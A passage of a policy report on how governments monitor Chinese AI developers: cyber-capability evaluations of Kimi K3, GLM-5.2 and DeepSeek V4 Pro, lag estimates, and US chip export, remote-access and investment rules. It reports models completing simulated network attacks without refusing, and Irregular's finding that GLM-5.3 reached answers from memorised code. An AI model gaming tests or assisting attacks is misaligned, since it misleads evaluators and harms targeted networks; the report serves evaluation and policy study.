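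Stanford researchers had a similar experience with their transparency index in December 2025. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not submit reports on their models, so the researchers wrote the reports themselves, as they also had to for Anthropic and xAI (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Moonshot, Tencent and ByteDance appear in neither index, which is a serious gap given how strong Moonshot's models are.

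### Weaker hacking skills and withheld weights

Chinese companies took more visible precautions in autumn 2026. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23. This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which had scored 33%, and the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement.

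Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba also scaled down offensive abilities in its recent models. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing its weights.

Withholding a model's weights protects against some misuse that filtering its training data cannot prevent. Alibaba can monitor how customers use Qwen4-Max and cut off an attacker, whereas someone who has downloaded Kimi can try to train it in the skills that filtering left out. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that filtering balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

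On October 16, China's commerce ministry proposed banning exports of certain AI hacking tools, and in early November the state planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards. Ding and Anderson present the companies' changes as following the ministry's proposal, but the proposal can't explain Moonshot's decision unless the company knew about it in advance. Moonshot released its model only a week after the proposal, and a company has to choose its training data well before release. Earlier government signals may explain the decision, as may the embarrassing findings that led to Moonshot's review in September.

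Safety worries probably played some part too. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm. In October, researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

Commercial motives seem to explain Alibaba's decision to withhold model weights at least as well as government pressure does. It withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025, long before the export proposal, and a company that wants to sell access to its best model has a reason not to release the weights for free. The proposal adds another reason, since it would restrict exports of weights but not API access. No public order shows that Beijing told Alibaba to withhold the weights.

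## What do governments learn by testing foreign models?

A government that tests a released Chinese model can learn what it can do and roughly how far it trails the best American models. Estimates of that lag in 2026 ranged from about three to eight months. If the developer has published the weights, the government doesn't need its agreement to run the tests. But the results usually arrive after the model is already available, and officials learn little about how the developer trained it or what it is building next.

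### Testing without the developer's help

CAISI, the testing body in the US Commerce Department, published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 and has since tested models from Moonshot and Z.ai. It explains its method most fully in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers with the settings that Z.ai recommends. It then repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores. Much lower scores would have suggested a mistake in CAISI's set-up, but CAISI reproduced Z.ai's results.

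A careless tester could easily make a foreign model look weaker than it is. On the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

CAISI did not use Z.ai's API. Running the weights privately keeps the test questions from the developer, which can record questions sent through its API and could train its next model on them. But large models are expensive to run. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If the developer hasn't published the weights, a government has to buy access like any other customer or ask for it.

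CAISI gives American models the same tasks for comparison. When it measures their capabilities, it uses versions without system-level safeguards, the filters that a company runs around a model to block dangerous requests. Ordinary customers can't turn these filters off, so CAISI presumably needs the American developers' help to measure the gap between American and Chinese models.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

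Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to release the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. They ran only a few of their tests, citing the specifics of the model's hosting setup.

One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 tasks built on real flaws in part of the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage it completes in turning a flaw into a working attack. The other was a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the full attack.

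| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench tasks completed to the most severe stage | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

The figures for the US models are averages, and the institutes do not name the models behind them (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The choice of models makes a large difference. In its GLM-5.2 assessment two weeks earlier, CAISI measured 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 on the same benchmark. These scores are all well below 76.2%, so the July comparison must have used stronger models or a different set-up. Kimi K3 was more than 40 points behind the unnamed US models but less than ten behind GPT-5.5,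 a model from April.

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so at least once, and the two best succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Even a low rate could help an attacker who can keep trying, since a 10% rate would give an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. But the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted way through. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

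Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. This narrows the practical gap between Kimi K3 and the American models, because an attacker can use all of Kimi K3's capabilities, while the American companies' customers have to get past filters that the testers had switched off. Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight-month estimate

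CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro was broader. The evaluation that CAISI (2026) published on May 1 used nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that psychologists use for exams, item response theory. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance that a model solves a task is

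p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. CAISI knows neither number in advance, so a computer searches for the values that best fit the whole record of which models solved which tasks. A model earns a high θ by solving tasks that most others fail. Because every model and task is on one scale, CAISI can compare models that took partly different sets of tests.

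DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI then plotted the scores against release dates and drew one trend line through the record-setting American models and another through the Chinese ones. The American line reached a given score about eight months before the Chinese line. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was about eight months older.

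### Do private tests create the gap?

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks the company chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's suite includes tests that outsiders cannot fully inspect, so critics could argue that these private tests produce most of the gap, and the scores give that argument some support.

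| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three mathematics tests | Public | 96–97% | 92–95% | 96–100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Public | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
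| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek is close to Opus 4.6 on most of the public tests and well behind it on the private ones. CAISI also gives each field equal weight. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only test of hacking, so each would count for a fifth of the total on these nine tests. Those two and PortBench, the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst, would make up half of the total.

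CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not pick them for their results. That answers the charge of cherry-picking, though benchmarks chosen in advance can still favour one side. Private tests also make sense, because a model may have seen the answers to public ones during training. The security firm Irregular found a related problem in Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code.

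Irregular had also seen memorisation in American closed models, so memorisation alone doesn't explain why Chinese models drop further on private tests. Saturation may also contribute. When every model scores above 90% in mathematics, the test can't separate them, and any real difference will appear only on harder tasks. DeepSeek also trailed badly on the hacking benchmark, which is hard and public, though CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's score from a sample of the tasks.

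*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from outside government, found the same pattern. Across 17 benchmarks, it put open models eight to ten months behind closed ones on private tests, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Critics are therefore right that the choice of tests changes the answer, but this doesn't show that the smaller gap is the true one. Private tests are probably the better guide to how a model will do on unfamiliar work.

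### Why estimates of the lag differ

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index from Epoch AI. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, May 2026) uses a different, general index from Epoch AI. The most recent figure is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by the AI researcher Raschka.

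| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | Chinese and US models in five fields | About 8 months |
| Edwards and Emberson, May | Open and closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, July | Open and closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general index | 93 days |

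UK AISI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones. It gave each open model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks, found a closed model with similar results and counted the months between their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On a simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November, a lag of seven months. The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

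DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than the headline range suggests. It was five months behind the frontier on the short tasks, but on the network it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the frontier. Its lag there must have been more than seven months, close to CAISI's estimate of eight, so the two governments disagree less about DeepSeek than their headlines suggest.

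Epoch AI built its hacking index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can construct exploits. Barry measured the lag on this index by finding when closed models first reached GLM-5.3's score. Epoch AI's general index gave a lag of only four months, which might suggest that Chinese models are particularly weak at hacking. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest the opposite. Overall, the model matched GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it about six months behind. In hacking, it matched Opus 4.6, which put it about four months behind. These results don't support a general rule about which skills Chinese labs copy or develop first.

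Raschka used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to count how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. The figure is low partly because he measured soon after a strong release. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index in October, 11 points more than Kimi K3 and three fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A lag measured this way shrinks when a strong open model comes out and grows when American companies release a better one. CAISI's trend lines smooth out these swings but are slower to show a real change.

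The comparisons also cover different sets of models. Raschka's figures include American open-weight models among the open ones (he put Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind), while any measure of open weights excludes closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. Every estimate covers only models that testers could access. The leading American labs have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese labs may too.

For people who defend computer networks, the hacking estimates matter most, because the lag is roughly the time they have to prepare before anyone can use a new ability. UK AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would soon match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos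 Preview could about five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but they cite CAISI's September 17 assessment, which ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Irregular's tests support that ranking but don't show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attack scenarios, the firm's best result for an open-weight model, and refused none.

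### What testers miss, and what early access adds

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, and CAISI (2026) published its findings on July 17, a month after anyone could download the model.

The Kimi K3 test shows that there can be a useful interval between a model's launch and the release of its weights. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) describes an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, according to which this interval is getting longer across the industry and the reasons for it are shifting from safety reviews to commercial decisions. Safety work can still cause a delay, as it did for the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, according to Abdullahi's article *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Foreign testers could use this time to warn of risks, though only a developer willing to listen would act on the warning.

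Models whose weights are not released, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are harder to test. A tester can still buy API access and measure what customers get. But the company can see the questions, change the model between tests or close the account, and the tester can't examine the model without its filters. The European Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market, but UK AISI and CAISI have no such power over a Chinese developer.

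A company may also publish the weights of a weaker version than the one it has. According to kv.by, Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training only for the open-weight version, so foreign governments can't download the original. They may also underestimate what the weaker version can do. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it did not try special techniques to improve their performance.

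Test scores also can't establish where a model's abilities came from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers distillation as one explanation for Kimi K3's weak hacking results. If Moonshot trained the model on Claude's answers, as a White House adviser alleged, the model would have learned little about hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. But the scores also fit a simpler explanation, that Moonshot had not yet trained the model much on hacking. The company attributes Kimi K3.1 Pro's large gains to cybersecurity material in its training data and practice tasks. A government would need Moonshot's training records to decide between the two explanations.

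Some American developers give government testers access before release. Testers can then try a model with its filters off, ask the developer's staff about odd results and report flaws while the company can still fix them. OpenAI has announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, according to thezvi's *AI #197*. The developer still sets the terms of this access. When a Chinese developer such as Moonshot or Z.ai publishes a model's weights, testers get less warning but more independence. They can keep a copy, run new tests on it years later and publish the results without asking the developer.

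## What do controls on chips, cloud services and investment reveal?

Controls on chips can give officials information earlier than tests of a finished model's capabilities, because a developer has to buy or rent hardware before it can train anything. The US government now learns a good deal from its export controls about where advanced AI chips go, something about who rents them, and almost nothing about training runs.

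The United States can collect this information because American companies design most of the chips that frontier developers want, and US export rules still apply to those chips abroad. Even after a foreign manufacturer builds one into a server, the owner may need an American licence to resell it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences. Applicants must tell BIS who is buying the goods, where they are going and what the buyer will use them for.

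The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) learns this only when a company applies for an export licence. If BIS refuses every application, companies stop applying, and if it exempts a buyer, the buyer's suppliers no longer need to apply. BIS learns the most when it grants licences with conditions, as the policy on sales to China shows.

### The conditions for H200 sales

Until January 2026, BIS normally refused to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips for China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for applicants that supply extra information, including:

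- how many of the chips they have shipped to American customers, with evidence that the total computing power sent to China is no more than half of what they have shipped at home;
- a description of the buyer's physical security and its know-your-customer checks, the steps it takes to establish who its own customers are;
- a list of the companies that will rent the chips remotely, if they are based in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have a parent there;
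- a certificate from an independent American laboratory that has tested a sample of the shipment.

The list of remote users is probably the most useful item. If Tencent bought H200s and planned to rent some to a smaller lab, BIS should learn the lab's name. The buyer and its cloud customers also can't share weights trained on the chips with anyone the licence doesn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this rule would stop a lab from publishing an open-weight model trained on licensed H200s.

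None of the nine certifications requires the applicant to state what model the buyer will train, when, or with how much compute. The applicant only confirms that the chips aren't for military, intelligence or weapons purposes. Much of the information is second-hand, because Nvidia submits the application but has to get the answers from its Chinese customer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely by whatever methods it considers appropriate. But American officials can't enter a Chinese data centre without Beijing's consent, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the H200 policy will be hard to enforce.

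Washington learned from the applications alone which Chinese companies wanted H200s and how many they wanted. BIS had expected about 100 extra applications a year under the policy, but Nvidia has little reason to submit more now that it no longer sells the chip to China.

### Exemptions in the Gulf, monthly reports in Southeast Asia

In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It made the approvals conditional on security and reporting requirements but gave no details of them in its announcement.

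The UAE has since needed fewer licences. A BIS rule from July, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), lets government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, receive advanced chips there without a licence. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep it. BIS expects the rule to reduce licence applications across all types of goods by about 50 a year.

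BIS can monitor less now that it no longer receives an application with the details of each purchase. It can still examine a company's record before approving it, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips, and so does Humain in Saudi Arabia.

BIS moved in the other direction with its rule on remote access, which took effect on November 19, 2026, and requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that American companies are exempt as customers if the supplier reports to BIS every month. Each report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any further users, the destination, the product, its computing performance, the quantity and the date. BIS can use these reports to keep a running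 count of chips by country and owner. A new Microsoft data centre in Malaysia would appear in that count, while one in Abu Dhabi would need neither a licence nor a report of this kind.

The same rule abolished an authorisation for data centres, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The authorisation had let BIS approve a foreign data centre in advance, subject to conditions on security and access, so that it could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. A broader authorisation scheme for trusted buyers remains.

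### Chinese companies on rented servers

Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips for several years, even though they were barred from buying them. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" based in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover renting, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS had also advised cloud companies that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the supplier sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

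ByteDance is the best-known example. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, an interview from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described the company as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud providers. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that a lot of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. His account is not an official record, and it doesn't show which models ByteDance trained there or how much of the capacity was used for training. The company could have used the servers to answer chatbot queries or recommend videos.

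BIS tightened its position in stages. In May 2025 it told suppliers to treat the training of AI models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Under guidance it issued on May 31, 2026, an exporter needs a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the recipient is (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). An exporter would therefore need a licence to ship to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Exporters have to trace the recipient's ownership before they ship, and BIS normally refuses the licence.

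The May guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using the chips they already had, but did not define the phrase. Its rules also depended on who received the chips, so a Malaysian-owned data centre could still buy chips and rent them to ByteDance.

The November rule covers that case by requiring a supplier to get a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the number of operations a chip performs per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example, 750 chips would need more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP, so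 any rented cluster that could complete a frontier training run in a few months would be well above the threshold.

A company can't easily avoid the rule by dividing the work. BIS counts access across data centres that share computing workloads, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when someone else uses the servers to train a model for a Chinese company. A data centre operator that had no part in importing the chips may still need a licence if its customers change after they arrive.

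Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a licence. If they comply, BIS could soon have its best list yet of Chinese computing capacity abroad, though operators may prefer to drop these customers. Suppliers must also obtain and keep records of a data centre's customer checks, including who owns the customers. They must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign, but they don't have to send the records to BIS unless it asks.

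| Where the chips go | What BIS receives |
|---|---|
| H200-class chips to China | Licence application with site security, customer checks and a list of remote users |
| A data centre that rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies | Licence application |
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, for an American company | Monthly report on owners, products and quantities |
| The same five countries, for other companies | Licence application |
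| The UAE, for an approved buyer | No licence application |
| A Chinese-owned company outside China | Licence application, normally refused |

As an exception, a data centre needs no licence if Chinese companies use it only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. The supplier must tell BIS about the arrangement. BIS would then know that the data centre exists, but would need evidence from inside it to establish that nobody was also training a language model there.

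BIS may also lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to expand its powers over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already applied when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urges companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Those reports could reveal several years of rentals. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's claims about earlier deployments contestable, and companies that dispute those claims have little reason to report themselves.

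Governments that host data centres may also collect their own records. According to The Vanguard USA, Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The Malaysian government would receive that information, and the US government would see it only if Malaysia shared it.

### The 2024 proposal to report training runs

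In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the start and end dates of the training run, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip, and how the customer protected the model's weights. Providers would have had 15 days to send it.

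The reporting requirement implemented part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on a separate Trump order from 2021, so the department could still revive them.

Even if the 2024 proposal had taken effect, it might have produced few reports about Chinese models. Biden's order set an interim threshold of 10^26 FLOP for the models it covered, and no released Chinese model was known to have reached that by October 2026. The proposal also applied only to American providers and their foreign resellers, not to a Malaysian company with its own servers. The November 2026 rule has a much wider geographical reach but requires information only about who is renting the computing power. The 2024 proposal would also have required information about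 what the customer was doing with it, which a government would need to know before a model's release.

### Locating a chip

A licence shows where a chip is supposed to go. Location verification is a technical check that the chip is still in the country it was licensed for. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses signal travel time. A trusted server in a known place sends a message to the chip, which signs it with the secret cryptographic key that modern AI chips can use to prove their identity, then sends it back. The server measures the delay to estimate how far away the chip is. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

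The delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

d ≤ v × t / 2

Here d is the distance between the server and the chip, v is the speed of the signal and t is the round-trip time. The 2 accounts for the signal travelling both ways. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km per second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km of the server. Light in optical fibre travels at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 km. The 1,500 km limit is safer because part of the connection might use radio, which is faster than fibre.

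If the server is in Kuala Lumpur and the chip is licensed for Malaysia, the nearest Chinese province is Hainan, about 1,900 km from the server. A reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in a data centre there or farther north. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 milliseconds. Slow equipment and indirect cables can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, so the method is better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that it has moved.

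How precisely the check can locate a chip depends on where the server is and how quickly the chip replies. If a chip took 10 milliseconds to reply to a server in Hanoi, much of southern China would be within range. Showing that the chip was still in Hanoi would require a reply in about a millisecond, which ordinary network delays might prevent. More servers in different directions would narrow the area. The check also depends on the chip's key staying secret, and a chip that doesn't reply might be in China, in storage or switched off.

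Location verification helps mainly by making the licence records more reliable, since they overstate the number of chips in Malaysia if some have been moved elsewhere. It can't show who is using the chips, so a lab in Beijing could train a model on a cluster in Johor while every chip passed its check. It also can't show whether the chips are training a frontier model or filtering spam.

### The bills in Congress

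The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check for advanced chips sent abroad. On December 4, 2026, it appeared likely to be added to the annual defence bill. The reporter Eastland wrote that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, had agreed the day before to include it and two other chip bills. Congress, which has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, still has to pass this one, and the president has to sign it.

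The bill's effect will depend largely on which checks the Commerce Department accepts. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the bill would allow inspections, sworn statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. Sworn statements would add little to the promises exporters already make. Signals are the hardest to evade, and a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that they were also the cheapest. The bill would not allow the government to switch off diverted chips.

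The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, objected in March that the requirements were untested and perhaps infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet them. On November 30 Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for identifying and locating chips, and make the results available for Commerce Department audits. The software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That weakens the industry's objection, although software that works for cooperative customers may not work against someone trying to hide a chip.

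The Remote Access Security Act would settle BIS's authority over rented computing power. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. A Senate version has sponsors from both parties, but the bill had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress begins on January 3.

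Some of its purpose may survive in the AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two bills headed for the defence package. Eastland reports that this bill includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips abroad. It would also block sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Under such a ban, companies would have no licences to apply for, so BIS couldn't use licensing to learn who in China wanted those chips.

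### How many chips have gone astray?

Official cases point to the diversion of at least hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips and servers. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers it valued at about $390 million. The charges reportedly followed evidence of smuggling to DeepSeek, according to Transformer. In December 2025 the US Justice Department described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. In March 2026 it charged three people in a case involving about $2.5 billion worth of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors alleged that at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

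If a chip and its share of the server cost $40,000 to $60,000, $510 million would buy about 8,500 to 13,000 chips. That is roughly the size of the cluster in the earlier example, enough for a training run above the EU threshold. Some of these allegations remain unproven, and adding the amounts together wouldn't give an estimate of all smuggling, because they cover only what investigators found.

Nvidia told MIT Technology Review in October that the chip diversion that authorities and journalists had found was insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. That may be true, but a single diverted shipment can matter a lot to one lab. American officials are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, on suspicion of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export controls.

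Enforcement cases provide this information slowly. The German company Bosch shipped sensors and car software to Huawei without the required licences from 2020 to 2024, and agreed to a $36 million penalty only in June 2026, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch had reported the violations itself. If a chip case took as long, developers could release several generations of models before the public learned where the chips had been.

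### Notices from American investors

The US Treasury learns about some Chinese developers from the people who finance them. Under outbound investment rules in force since January 2025, Americans must notify the Treasury of certain investments in Chinese AI companies, and may not make others. The main compute thresholds are:

| What the Chinese company develops | Rule for American investors |
|---|---|
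| An AI system trained with more than 10^23 FLOP | Notify the Treasury |
| An AI system trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Any AI system trained with more than 10^25 FLOP | Prohibited |

The prohibition also covers systems designed only for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, regardless of their compute. Systems meant for some other purposes, such as hacking or controlling robots, require a notice even below 10^23 FLOP.

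An investor must send the notice within 30 days of completing a deal. The notice identifies the Chinese company, its owners, the size of the investment, the technology that brings the company under the rules, and its known uses and customers. To find out which rule applies, the investor has to ask the company about its training compute. A start-up that would ignore a question from the US government may well answer an investor because it wants the funding.

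But the rules produce the least information about the most capable developers. An older model such as DeepSeek's V3 falls in the range that requires a notice, but the largest known Chinese training runs exceed 10^25 FLOP, so Americans are barred from investing in their developers. Lawful investors therefore have no deals to report to the Treasury. Investors can also buy publicly traded shares without notifying the Treasury, which exempts most American investment in Alibaba and Tencent from the notice requirement.

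The Treasury keeps the notices confidential but may share information with allied governments for national security purposes. The thresholds could soon change, because in December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to issue new regulations.

### Do strict controls leave less to see?

Export controls may push Chinese developers onto hardware that no outsider can track. A lab that can neither buy American chips nor rent them in Malaysia will probably train on Huawei's Ascend chips in China. It can do so without being vetted by an American supplier, leaving records with a cloud company in a third country, or having a foreign server estimate the chips' location from how quickly they reply. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Ascend chips risked breaking American rules, but a Chinese lab training at home has little reason to worry about that.

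Supporters of the controls can reply that chip sales involved little monitoring before the controls existed. Until the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, Nvidia could sell them to most Chinese companies without telling the government what the chips were for. The controls are also mainly meant to limit how much compute Chinese developers have, and a shortage of chips slows a lab down whether or not anyone is monitoring it.

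That reply is persuasive for chips sold to China, where a licence mostly records a buyer's promises that American officials can't easily check. It is weaker for rented servers in third countries, because the operator can see who its customers are and how many chips each uses, and a friendly host government can inspect the site. If the November rule drives Chinese companies out of those data centres, Washington will lose one of the few places where it could learn about their training runs before the resulting models are released. BIS reviews licence applications for these data centres case by case, so it could approve some Chinese customers on condition that the operator reports their large training runs, though the rule doesn't require this.

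## What can be inferred about training runs that are not disclosed?

Outsiders can use satellite images, power equipment and chip sales to estimate how much computing power a site or company has, at best to within about a factor of two. They can rarely tell how much of it went into training a particular model. To estimate that, analysts depend mostly on what developers publish. For some Chinese models, they also have traces that the developers left when they used American models.

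An estimate from hardware multiplies four numbers:

C ≈ n × s × u × t

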